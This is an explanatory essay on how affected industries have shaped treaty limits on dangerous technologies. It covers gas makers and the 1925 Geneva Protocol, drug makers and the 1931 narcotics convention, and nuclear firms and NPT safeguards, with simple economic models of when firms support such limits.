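# How affected industries have shaped binding limits on dangerous technologies

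## What a binding limit is and why a firm might want one

A binding limit is a cap or ban on an activity that a treaty or law requires those it covers to obey. Over the past century governments have agreed such limits on poison gas, narcotic drugs, nuclear fuel, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and several other dangerous technologies. Private companies own many of the plants and much of the know-how, so the limits that states negotiate usually impose duties on firms. Those firms (the affected industry) have fought some limits, helped write others and occasionally campaigned for one.

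### Pledges, laws and treaties

A voluntary pledge is a promise that a firm or an industry makes about its own conduct and may later withdraw. It can still help firms head off a new law. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1999), consumers find it costly to organise for a law, and firms can keep them from trying by restraining themselves first. Lenox (2004) observed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that trade associations often coordinate such promises in the hope of improving the whole industry's reputation.

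A national law carries penalties. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to report on them and to admit inspectors. A plant that fails to keep adequate records can be prosecuted. The government office in charge collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK National Authority's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

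A treaty binds states, which must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so, under Articles 26 and 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It usually affects companies only through the national laws that carry it out. The 1996 Act, for example, puts into British law the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. A firm may therefore have the same duties under a purely national law as under a treaty, and the difference is whether its competitors abroad have them too. Some treaties add a non-party trade restriction, which limits trade in the controlled goods with states that have not joined.

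Limits also differ in form. A ban forbids an activity. A quantity cap permits it up to a fixed amount, as the US oil import quotas of the 1960s did. A licensing requirement permits it only for those a regulator has approved. British law on toxic chemicals bans making chemical weapons and requires a licence to produce, possess or use certain very toxic substances for peaceful purposes.

Some thresholds that look like caps only trigger inspections. The UK National Authority's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains that a plant becomes open to international inspection if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of a "Schedule 3" chemical, one that has been used in weapons but also has large commercial uses. The plant may still make as much of the chemical as it likes for peaceful purposes.

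A limit on AI compute would forbid developers from training a model with more than a set number of computing operations, or require a licence to do so. A capability limit would cap what a model can do, or cap a measured score used as a proxy for that ability.

### Verification, and why it threatens trade secrets

Verification means the declarations, measurements and inspections that show whether states and firms are keeping to a limit. It begins with a declaration, a report of what a site makes, uses or holds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Convention's agency, then selects declared sites for routine inspections, which require no accusation against the firm, using an algorithm that weighs the risk each site presents.

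The UK guide describes an inspection at a plant that handles "Schedule 2" chemicals, which have limited commercial use and could serve as weapons. The plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of the visit, which may last 96 hours. Inspectors look over the site and then calculate a mass balance, comparing what the plant produced and bought with what it consumed, sold, exported, discarded and lost. Any missing quantity might have gone into a weapon. The inspectors need production records, sales invoices, delivery notes and stock figures for the past three years, and they often ask for process diagrams.

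Much of that paperwork would interest a competitor. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, identified the loss of trade secrets as the American chemical industry's main worry about inspections, because the teams would include people from rival economies. A firm's potential losses would depend on how often inspectors came, what they already knew, whether they meant to spy, and whether anyone would pay well for what they learned. The Office thought the added danger might be marginal, since there were many other ways to steal industrial secrets, and might be manageable if companies prepared.

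Challenge inspections are harsher. A state that suspects another of cheating can demand a visit to any site, declared or not, on 12 hours' notice, and inspectors may work there around the clock for up to 84 hours. No state had requested one when the UK National Authority wrote its guide.

The drafters addressed the secrecy problem through managed access, a set of rules that let a site protect its secrets while still showing that it complies. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows the host of a challenge inspection to remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether relevant chemicals are present. The host may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it covers up is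 not evidence of a violation, for instance by lifting part of a shroud. Firms can use similar measures in routine inspections, though British officials advise them to do so sparingly, because habitual shrouding arouses suspicion.

The firm still bears some risk. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the OPCW to the minimum information it needs and binds its staff to secrecy for five years after they leave. But it also frees the OPCW from liability if a staff member leaks information. US chemical companies wanted a simple procedure for claiming compensation.

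### How firms act on a limit

Firms can intervene at every stage. Early on they may dispute the science behind a limit or fund their own research, and they lobby ministers and legislators over whether to have a rule at all. Technical knowledge counts for more once governments have decided to negotiate, and companies then lend engineers and lawyers to help draft the definitions, thresholds and inspection procedures. Governments also turn to companies for advice. The outside reviewers of the Office of Technology Assessment's study included staff of DuPont, Dow Chemical and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body.

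A firm may also host a trial inspection, a practice visit to a working plant to test draft rules. After governments sign a treaty, the firm can campaign for or against ratification, the step by which a state formally accepts the treaty's obligations. Meanwhile, it may be developing a substitute for the product or method the limit threatens, and if it succeeds, it may reverse its view of the limit.

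It is often hard to tell from a firm's conduct alone whether it wants binding limits or is trying to prevent them. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes two cases in which chemical companies voluntarily improved their environmental performance. The Chemical Manufacturers Association used the improvements to discourage rules that would have raised costs across the industry, while DuPont used them to encourage rules that raised its rivals' costs.

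### Why a firm may support a limit

A company under a strict domestic rule can lose customers to foreign competitors that don't have to follow it. A company that expects such a rule anyway may prefer a treaty that puts the same burden on everyone, which is what firms mean when they ask for a level playing field. The treaty may also be milder than the domestic rule it displaces. In a federal country, the same reasoning can lead firms to seek preemption, a national law that overrides stricter or conflicting state laws.

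A firm may also support a limit because it expects to benefit from it. A firm that owns a substitute gains a market when a limit forces buyers to switch. One whose products the public associates with poisoning or pollution may want to repair its reputation. A limit can also have side benefits. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the Chemical Weapons Convention to lead eventually to looser US export controls on trade with some member states, and considered this a strong incentive for American chemical companies to support it.

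A firm might also support a rule because it hurts competitors more than itself, a strategy called raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals quit. Raising rivals' costs is cheaper because the firm need not give up any profit in the meantime. The firm also gains even if its rivals stay in business, because they produce less and it can charge more. For example, a mandatory product standard may exclude competitors at almost no cost to a firm that already meets it.

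Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors who follow its price. Suppose a rule raises the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC and the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) by ΔMC. If the rule leaves total demand unchanged, the dominant firm is sure to profit when

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

where σ is its market share, ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and εₛ how strongly the fringe expands output when the price rises. Take a market share of one half, with ε at 0.5 and εₛ at 1. The right-hand side comes to 2, so the firm gains if the rule adds more than twice as much to its rivals' marginal cost as to its own average cost. If buyers could not cut back at all, the figure would fall to 1. The model leaves out any harm to the public that the rule prevents, so a limit can pass this test and still be worth having.

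A difference in size may be enough to create the necessary gap in costs. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman has pointed out that large established firms can handle the expense of US drug approval far better than small innovators can. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise expected chemical declarations to burden smaller companies proportionately more.

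### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture is the shaping of a rule or regulator to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. Economists associate the idea mainly with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although he did not use the phrase there. He wrote that an industry as a rule obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He argued that industries want the state to provide subsidies, keep out new entrants, curb competing products and help fix prices. On his account, they tend to prefer entry barriers over subsidies, because new entrants would claim a share of the subsidies. The public pays, but each voter loses too little to make organising worthwhile, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

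Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks. This pattern fits his theory, but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and less danger from heavy trucks, so legislators who cared only about safety might have set similar limits. They add that industries fought many of the environmental rules of Stigler's time, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without showing that one existed. Peltzman's later version of the theory, in which regulators balance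 the demands of several groups and no single industry gets everything it wants, is easier to defend.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how private and public motives work together. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers support the same laws because they can then sell illegal alcohol without legal competition. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that lasting social regulation needs both groups, with Baptists making the moral case and bootleggers supplying money and political effort. Bootleggers want the shops closed but don't want people to drink less, so the details of a rule reveal more about their influence than its stated purpose does.

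One of Yandle's examples is the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned low-sulphur coal. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states celebrated, as did most environmental groups. *There's money in the air* (1997), a study of DuPont and the ban on CFCs, calls such coalitions "the green and the greedy".

Many limits offer the affected industry no such gain. Oye and Maxwell (1994) found from a set of environmental cases in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that rules tend to be stable when they benefit the regulated firms and spread the costs thinly over everyone else. When a few firms bear heavy costs and the benefits are diffuse, those firms organise better than the beneficiaries and the rule is unstable. Oye and Maxwell proposed compensating these firms to give them a stake in the rule.

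### An invented example

Consider a firm that earns 100 with no rule. A rule that binds only its own country would cut this to 60, because customers would turn to foreign suppliers. A treaty that binds its rivals too would leave it with 85: the firm still pays to comply, but keeps more of its customers. If there is no treaty, the domestic rule will come with probability p, and the firm can expect to earn

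100(1 − p) + 60p = 100 − 40p.

The firm prefers the treaty when its earnings under the treaty, 85, exceed its expected earnings without one, 100 − 40p, which is true when p is above 0.375. If p is 0.2, the firm expects to earn 92 without a treaty and will oppose the treaty. If p is 0.5, the firm expects to earn 80 without a treaty and will support it. The calculation assumes that the treaty would replace the domestic rule and that the firm cares only about its average earnings.

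A firm earns more under the treaty if it can sell a substitute for the restricted technology, and less if inspectors learn its trade secrets. Either effect shifts the point at which the firm switches between opposing and supporting the treaty.

| The firm's situation | Earnings under the treaty | It prefers the treaty when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 85 | above 0.375 |
| Its substitute earns an extra 10 | 95 | above 0.125 |
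| Its substitute earns an extra 20 | 105 | anything, even zero |
| It expects to lose secrets worth 10 | 75 | above 0.625 |
| Managed access halves that loss | 80 | above 0.5 |
| It expects to lose secrets worth 25 | 60 | never |

The expected loss of 10 might represent a one-in-ten chance that a competitor obtains a process worth 100. In this example, managed access can lead a firm to support a treaty without any change in the limit. In the last row, the firm would be no worse off under a domestic rule than under the treaty, even if the domestic rule were certain.

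Firms in the same industry can disagree about whether to support a treaty. A foreign rival whose government plans no rule faces no disadvantage at home that a treaty would remove, and it would gain customers if the first firm's country acted alone. It will oppose the treaty unless it has a substitute to sell.

The first firm can also try to lower p, the probability of a domestic rule. Suppose p is 0.5, so the treaty is worth 85 to the firm and waiting is worth 80. If a voluntary pledge costs the firm 2 and lowers p to 0.3, making the pledge and waiting is worth 86. The firm then does better to make the pledge and let the treaty fail, which is the kind of self-restraint Maxwell and colleagues had in mind.

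## 1925 to 1931: gas makers block a treaty and drug makers bargain over a production cap

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, forbids its parties to use poisonous gas or bacteriological weapons against one another in war. It is barely a page long and provides for no declarations, inspections or agency to carry them out. It also does not restrict the development, production or stockpiling of gas, so a chemical company in a member state could keep making it. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, compares the ban to a contract, since a party attacked with gas may reply with gas and is not bound toward states that have not joined. Several governments stated both points when they ratified.

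### Why the ban left production alone

Governments had considered limits on manufacture and export, but gave up on both. In 1920 military advisers to the League of Nations concluded that limiting production in peacetime would not stop anyone from using gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. A subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 took a similar view, because several war gases had large and growing peacetime uses. Some members thought that laws might cap the quantity of certain gases, but most considered even that impracticable. The US delegation overrode the subcommittee and won a ban on use, in a treaty that also covered submarines. France refused to ratify the treaty because of its submarine clauses, and it never took effect.

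The United States tried again in May 1925, at a League conference on the arms trade. Theodore Burton, the congressman who led its delegation, proposed a ban on exporting gases intended for war. He admitted that someone would have to draw a line between war gases and industrial ones. He also saw that the ban would leave countries without a chemical industry unable to arm themselves with gas, while producing countries kept their own supply.

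The proposed trade ban failed because chemical plants were unevenly spread among countries. General de Marinis of Italy argued that banning trade without banning use would give gas-producing powers a disproportionate advantage. Smaller states would have had to find ways to make gas themselves. The delegates instead agreed on a separate protocol that banned use but did not restrict trade. This inequality had therefore shaped the text before American opponents began their campaign against it.

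### The American campaign

General Amos Fries, the head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, led the opposition to the Protocol. He had run a similar campaign after the war to keep the Service, which the army had created in 1918. According to *U.S. Chemical Warfare Service*, an online history, he gave speeches, wrote articles and enlisted chemical companies and the American Chemical Society. Congress made the Service a permanent branch of the army in 1920. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, from the same history, lists the same allies in the campaign against the Protocol, along with several veterans' groups.

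The treaty's opponents argued mainly that gas was humane. In December 1925 the Chemical Warfare Service (1925) published a general's opinion of gas in its monthly magazine under the headline "A powerful but humane weapon". Chemists had made the same argument in August, when more than a thousand members of the American Chemical Society, meeting in Los Angeles, adopted resolutions calling the prohibition a menace to humanity and to the safety of the United States. They argued that giving up gas meant going back to the old butchery, and that ratification would hamper research for national defence. According to the encyclopedia entry *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, the Service also maintained that bans on gas did not work and that owning it was the best deterrent.

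The Senate took up the Protocol in December 1926, after its Foreign Relations Committee reported favourably on it. The biologist Matthew Meselson describes the debate in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*. It opened with a letter from General John Pershing, the wartime commander of American forces in Europe, who urged ratification and warned that research might produce a gas able to poison whole populations. Senator James Wadsworth, who chaired the Military Committee, answered that gas had been "the least cruel of any in the last war". Other opponents of ratification backed him with casualty statistics and letters from officers and veterans' organisations. They argued that gas had put many men out of action but had killed or permanently injured a smaller share of them than explosives did.

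Meselson thought this claim could be seriously challenged, but the Protocol's supporters seemed unprepared to do so. Instead, they corrected misreadings of the text and promised that the country could still prepare for gas warfare. Opponents also had the National Association for Chemical Defense, a large lobby formed to prevent ratification, while supporters had no comparable organisation. The Senate sent the Protocol back to committee without voting on it, and in 1947 President Truman withdrew it as obsolete.

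### How much the chemical industry mattered

NTI, a US organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, attributes the failure to lobbying by the Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry. The Service had more to lose than the industry. The Protocol would have had little effect on chemical companies, since it neither limited their output nor opened their plants to inspection. They might have lost military orders, but there were few to lose. According to the encyclopedia entry, the US military obtained no toxins between 1922 and 1937. The Service had only recently escaped abolition, and a country that renounced gas would have had less reason to pay for a gas corps.

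Gas makers helped to block the treaty, but the army's gas specialists had the stronger motive and took the lead. They did not speak for the whole army, since Pershing opposed them and the Protocol's supporters told the Senate that the War Department backed ratification. Veterans probably swayed the debate more than industry did, because men who had been through gas attacks could call gas humane without seeming self-interested. The alliance resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that its members united to stop a rule rather than support one.

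The lobbying may also have mattered less than the mood of the country. A few years earlier the Senate had unanimously approved the Washington treaty, which banned gas in the same words. Benjamin Cohen, a US diplomat quoted by Meselson, said in 1952 that America had since been retreating into isolationism and feared treaties that came from Geneva, the League's home. NTI suggests that having a senator on the delegation also helped the Washington treaty. The Senate held part of the 1926 debate in secret, apparently without an official record, and no roll call shows what persuaded each senator.

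The United States did not return to the question until November 1969, when President Nixon announced that he would ask the Senate to approve the Protocol (Baxter and Buergenthal, *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925*). In 1970 the US State Department recommended that the Senate consent while reserving the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. The American Chemical Society dropped its opposition that September. US forces had been using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and officials maintained that the Protocol did not prohibit these. The Senate consented in December 1974 by a vote of 90 to 0, and the president ratified the Protocol on 22 January 1975 (FAS, *Geneva Protocol*). Chemical companies also changed sides, and later helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

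### The plan to share out the drug market

Drug makers faced a limit on output itself. In the late 1920s their factories legally made far more narcotics than medicine required, and part of the surplus reached the illicit market. *Illicit Drugs*, a Press Association news report from November 1930, cites a League committee's estimate that the world's legitimate needs were 84½ tons a year of medical opium, morphine, codeine, cocaine and heroin combined.

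An earlier convention, also signed at Geneva in 1925, had regulated trade in these drugs, but it named only morphine and heroin among the drugs that factories made from opium. Some manufacturers switched to close chemical relatives such as benzoylmorphine, which had no medical advantage. They did so simply to supply addicts, according to *Esters of Morphine*, an article from the UN's drugs office (UNODC).

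In February 1930, the League's Opium Advisory Committee agreed on a plan under which each country would estimate its medical and scientific needs, and manufacturers and governments would then agree on quotas for the producing countries (Poverty Bay Herald, *Control of Drugs*, 1930). Officials from those countries met in London that autumn under Sir Malcolm Delevingne of the British Home Office. *O Japão e as Drogas na Liga das Nações* (Fagundes, 2022) reconstructs the bargaining from League records. The proposed quotas would have given Germany 39.97% of the world's morphine production, Switzerland 25.20%, France 21% and Britain 13.83%. For cocaine, Germany would have had 49.30%, France 20%, Britain 15% and the Netherlands 10.28%.

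The quotas would have given established producers the kind of protection from new entrants that Stigler expected industries to seek. The plan also included a central office to approve every export order, and the manufacturers proposed to run it as part of their own association. Only the Soviet Union objected. The meeting insisted that the League keep control of the office but otherwise made no recommendation on the proposal. Otto Anselmino, a member of the League board that collected drug statistics, had earlier favoured a cartel in which private makers would fix a world price and divide the markets without government involvement.

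### Why the quotas failed

The producers could not agree on quotas. Germany, France and Switzerland accepted the proposed shares, but Britain thought its own was unfair. The League's staff had recommended basing quotas on recent legal exports, and Delevingne reported no apparent connection between the proposed shares and recent production. Talks with the private manufacturers were unfinished when the meeting ended. Dawes (1930), the US ambassador, reported by telegram that the delegates had left London without a deal on quotas.

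Newer producers had even less reason to accept. Three factories had opened in and around Istanbul within three years, and according to the London report none of their output went to the legal market. The Turkish government offered to regulate them in return for a third of world production. Japan had built up its drug industry when European supplies stopped during the First World War, and now wanted to sell to the rest of Asia. The draft gave Japan no share because it counted only countries that already exported on a large scale. Japan's delegate, Naotake Sato, called the scheme exclusive and discriminatory, and said it would prevent buyers from choosing their suppliers.

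The final conference met in Geneva in May 1931, as the Depression worsened and European banks began to fail. According to *The global political economy of scheduling* (McAllister, 2004), governments did not want to restrict profitable exports during the downturn. Most countries made no drugs and wanted to buy them as cheaply as possible, so they had little reason to protect a few sellers from competition.

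The United States had no complete plan of its own. Caldwell, who chaired its delegation, told the conference that no proposal was entirely acceptable and suggested limiting the raw materials that factories could use (Caldwell 1931). In June the delegates voted 27 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to work from Japanese and French proposals instead of the quota plan. Caldwell voted with the majority once it was clear that nobody could arrange the quotas. Britain, Denmark and the Soviet Union voted against.

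### How the ceiling worked

The conference produced the Convention for Limiting the Manufacture and Regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs, whose text appears in the US State Department's *Treaty Series No. 863* (1931). By 1 August each year, every government had to send the League's Permanent Central Board an estimate for each drug for the following year. The estimate covered how much the country needed for medicine and science, how much its factories would convert into other drugs, and how much it wished to hold in stock. The government also had to explain its method and disclose any safety margin.

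A four-member Supervisory Body then examined the estimates. It could ask for explanations but could change an estimate only with the government's consent, so a government determined to exaggerate its needs risked little more than embarrassment. If a government sent no estimate, the Body wrote one, even for countries outside the treaty. It had to send the complete set to governments by 1 November.

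Article 6 turned the estimates into a ceiling on what each country's factories could make, and Article 7 required deductions from it:

permitted output = medical use + conversion + export orders + additions to stock − net imports − seized drugs put to use − last year's excess

Suppose a hypothetical country starts the year with 150 kg of morphine and wants a reserve of 200 kg. It has no separate government stock and uses no seized drugs. In the first year, its factories make 30 kg too much.

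| Morphine, in kg | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and scientific use | 400 | 400 |
| Conversion into codeine | 600 | 600 |
| Export orders | 250 | 250 |
| Addition needed to reach the reserve | 50 | 0 |
| Less imports | −100 | −100 |
| Less last year's excess | 0 | −30 |
| **Permitted output** | **1,200** | **1,120** |
| Actual output | 1,230 | 1,120 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 230 | 200 |

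The 30 kg comes off the next year's allowance, and the stock returns to its target. The convention similarly required a country to subtract morphine it had set aside for conversion but not used, and any excess stock it held when the rules took effect.

McAllister describes the outcome as a retreat from limiting manufacture to tracking the trade. Article 6 did limit manufacture, but it didn't fix anyone's share. If the invented country's firms won another 100 kg of export orders in the first year, their ceiling would rise to 1,300 kg. The buyers' estimates limited the total. When a country's imports exceeded its estimates, the Board had to alert all the parties, who could not then authorise new exports to it that year, except on a supplementary estimate or for urgent humanitarian reasons. A similar check applied to countries bound by neither this convention nor the 1925 one. Before approving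 a shipment to such a country of 5 kg or more of the more strictly controlled drugs, a government had to ask the Board whether the shipment would push the country over its estimate.

Each manufacturer had to report to its government every quarter on the raw materials it received, the drugs it made and sold, and its remaining stock. It could normally hold no more than six months' supply of raw material, a rule close to what the Americans had wanted. Governments passed summaries to the Board, which sent no inspectors into factories. UNODC's *Legal Trade in Narcotics in 1951* describes how the Board used the figures. For each country and drug, the Board drew up a yearly balance sheet and compared the result with the declared stock. In the paper's example, the first year should end with 150 + 1,230 + 100 − 1,250 = 230 kg, so a government that declared only 180 kg would have to explain the missing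 50 kg. The Board also traced shipments between countries, and had opened 106 investigations into them since its previous report.

### What the drug makers won and lost

The established European firms lost their guaranteed shares and their hope of running the export office, but all makers kept the right to compete for orders. The convention also protected makers' business information by barring the Board from publishing figures in a way that would help speculators or injure legitimate commerce.

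Germany's manufacturers won the clearest concession. They made most of the world's codeine, a milder painkiller obtained from morphine, and the German delegation refused to sign unless codeine got lighter regulation. It argued that doctors would have less reason to choose codeine over morphine if both required the same paperwork. McAllister calls the argument plausible, though many advocates of strict control disagreed. The delegates put codeine and one similar drug in Group II, which was exempt from the reporting rules on retail sales and on ordinary medicines containing these drugs. Countries could also report their trade in them yearly instead of quarterly.

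Heroin makers kept their product after a proposal to abolish its manufacture tied 9 to 9 in the conference's technical committee, although the technical experts strongly favoured it. The convention instead banned heroin exports, except at the request of a government that had no heroin industry. It also closed the loophole for makers of benzoylmorphine and similar drugs by covering the whole chemical family, and barred trade in new products of this kind until a government was satisfied that they had medical or scientific value.

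The convention could take effect only after 25 states had joined, including at least four of France, Germany, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. That gave producers some protection against rivals in countries that stayed out, though four of these eight could still have stayed out. It entered into force on 9 July 1933, according to the United Nations' *Convention for limiting the Manufacture and regulating the Distribution of Narcotic Drugs*, and a broader 1961 treaty replaced it.

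According to McAllister, firms soon began lobbying medical authorities to put their own drugs in the more lightly controlled of the two groups, and they disparaged competitors' products. In many Western countries they also took on much of the cost of enforcement, and in return officials listened favourably to their views on classification and trade. Firms also had an incentive to develop drugs that the controls did not cover. Amphetamines and barbiturates stayed outside the controls for decades, and Western industrial states with large drug industries delayed an international treaty on them until 1971.

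### A ban without inspection and a cap with accounts

The Geneva Protocol provided no way to check on a state before it used gas, and the main remedy it left after an attack was retaliation. The United Nations did not set up a procedure for investigating alleged use until 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, with the Protocol as its legal basis. The narcotics convention could expose a suspicious gap in a country's figures within a year or so, without foreign inspectors. But its accounts covered only what governments knew and were willing to report. At the London meeting, for example, Turkey could not estimate what its three factories produced.

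Accounting also suited narcotics better than it would have suited gas. Governments could estimate how much morphine their doctors and laboratories needed, and the world total was small. Demand for the war gases with large industrial uses had no comparable limit. A League committee also warned in 1924 that a neighbour with a large chemical industry could make gas secretly in any of its ordinary factories.

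The drug makers accepted much heavier duties than any the Protocol would have put on chemical companies. One likely reason is that the convention left them a lawful market and let them influence its rules, while the Protocol gave no benefit to companies that made gas.

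## 1946 to 1972: nuclear firms narrow the inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority, rather than companies or national governments, should control dangerous nuclear work. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a panel of advisers wrote for the State Department that March, advised against relying on inspectors to police plants that rival nations owned, because the same materials can fuel a power station or a bomb. Instead, the authority would own or run the uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, leaving only safer work to others. Bernard Baruch, a financier, took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June and added penalties that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed.

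The Baruch Plan would have left private firms with few commercial interests to protect. By the mid-1960s, however, companies in several countries were building reactors and planning fuel plants, and governments had returned to the idea of national plants with international inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, forbids states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires those states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are the verification system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957. The treaty does not require the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France or China to accept safeguards, so their companies could expect to escape inspection.

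### What the firms feared

Hughes (1967) reported in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a State Department intelligence memorandum, that several West German critics of the treaty feared IAEA inspectors from Communist countries would steal nuclear technology. Some also expected the Soviet Union to hinder German research by alleging that civilian projects had a military purpose. Fritz Berg, the president of the Federation of German Industry, was among those who thought the treaty would deprive the country of technical benefits. The worry about espionage lasted longest among companies that made and processed fuel. According to the *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, one German diplomat called it a dead issue, but a colleague insisted that it was still a major concern for these companies.

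Japanese companies organised early. Japan planned commercial power stations and fuel plants for the 1970s, and in July 1967 the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, set up a committee to give the government its views on the treaty. Takeda, in *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime*, says a subcommittee concluded that inspections should be impartial, should not disturb peaceful work and should not vary between inspectors. Executives from Toshiba and other companies helped prepare for talks with American officials that November. At the talks, Japanese industry complained that existing IAEA inspections did not necessarily protect industrial secrets. The Americans saw no problem and defended the rules' flexibility, which the Japanese thought would lead to unequal treatment.

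Inspections could also cost money, for instance if a plant had to stop work while inspectors measured its stock. The treaty did not impose this cost on competitors in nuclear-armed states. In February 1972 the CIA (1972) reported that West German industrialists wanted the IAEA to verify civilian plants rather than inspect them, because rigorous inspections might put them at a commercial disadvantage against countries such as France.

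Industry's complaints were only part of the opposition, and perhaps the smaller part. Hughes judged that the deepest German objections were political and military, including resentment of permanent second-class status. In *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a paper now in the National Security Archive, US officials preparing for a presidential trip to Germany that April more bluntly traced all of Germany's problems with the treaty to its reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for good. Commercial secrecy was an easier objection to raise in public, and negotiators could do something about it.

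### What governments offered

President Johnson tried to answer the charge of discrimination on 2 December 1967. He promised that, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect every American nuclear activity except those with "direct national security significance". The offer covered private as well as government plants, the N.Z. Press Association reported. Britain made a similar offer.

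The offers did little to equalise the burden, because American firms had accepted equal treatment in principle but were rarely inspected. Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, found that the IAEA had made very limited use of its access to the treaty's five nuclear-armed states, mainly because inspections cost money and there is little point in checking whether a country that already has bombs is diverting fuel to make them. In 1996 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering all nuclear material in those five states and in India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA then needed for its existing work.

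Article IV of the treaty gave the civil industry a more general assurance by recognising an "inalienable right" to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Japan's foreign ministry later counted this article among the results of its lobbying, though Takeda notes that other countries had pressed for many of the same provisions.

West Germany also had protection through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already ran its own inspections in the six Common Market countries. A British file at the Wilson Center, a US research institute, records fears in all six capitals that the IAEA would take over Euratom's powers and expose firms to commercial espionage by inspectors from nuclear-armed states (*German Views on Non-Proliferation*). According to a State Department history, American negotiators insisted that Euratom's safeguards survive. The eventual arrangement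 let Euratom keep its inspectors while the IAEA checked their findings.

This created a new inequality for Japan, which belonged to no such group. The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012) reports that Japan first sought equality with the nuclear-armed states and then, when the United States resisted, asked for the same treatment as Euratom. Japan signed the treaty in early 1970 but said it would look closely at the inspection terms before ratifying.

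### Industry's terms in the model agreement

The treaty left those terms to later agreements between each state and the IAEA. A committee open to all the agency's members met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971 to write a model agreement. It produced the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

States with large nuclear industries had leverage in these talks because many had signed the treaty but made ratification depend on the outcome. Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, a collection of essays by five of the negotiators, describes the talks from West Germany's side. Countries with little nuclear activity wanted a quick agreement and would have accepted the existing inspection system. The industrial states wanted limits on what inspectors could see and how long they could stay, and they got both.

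One of the five essayists, Ryukichi Imai, worked for the Japan Atomic Power Company. He wanted the IAEA to rely heavily on each state's own accounts and on statistics, with inspectors as only one tool among several, and to divide the fuel cycle into blocks within which companies could keep their processes secret. Imai wrote in the same collection that the committee had accepted most of the important principles. This is unusually direct evidence of industry's influence, because he had attended many of the meetings and saw in the text what his friends had wanted.

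The model agreement protects commercial secrets in several ways:

- The IAEA may demand only the minimum information it needs, and must keep it confidential.
- A state can have inspectors study sensitive design documents on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna.
- It can ask for a separate accounting area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out.
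- It can reject any inspector the IAEA proposes, although repeated refusals may go to the agency's governing board.

In routine inspections, IAEA inspectors may visit only "strategic points", which the state and the agency agree on in advance as places where nuclear material is easy to measure, contain or watch. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission explained that this limit would give inspectors less opportunity to learn anything of commercial value. Chemical firms later obtained managed access for a similar purpose.

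### How the accounting works

INFCIRC/153 makes material accounting the main safeguard. Like the narcotics Board's balance sheets, it compares the books with the stock, but nuclear inspectors can measure the stock themselves. The difference, worked out for each accounting area of a plant, is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured waste − closing stock

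Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 985 kg and discards 5 kg as waste. Its books should show 50 kg at the end of the year. If the stocktaking finds 47 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

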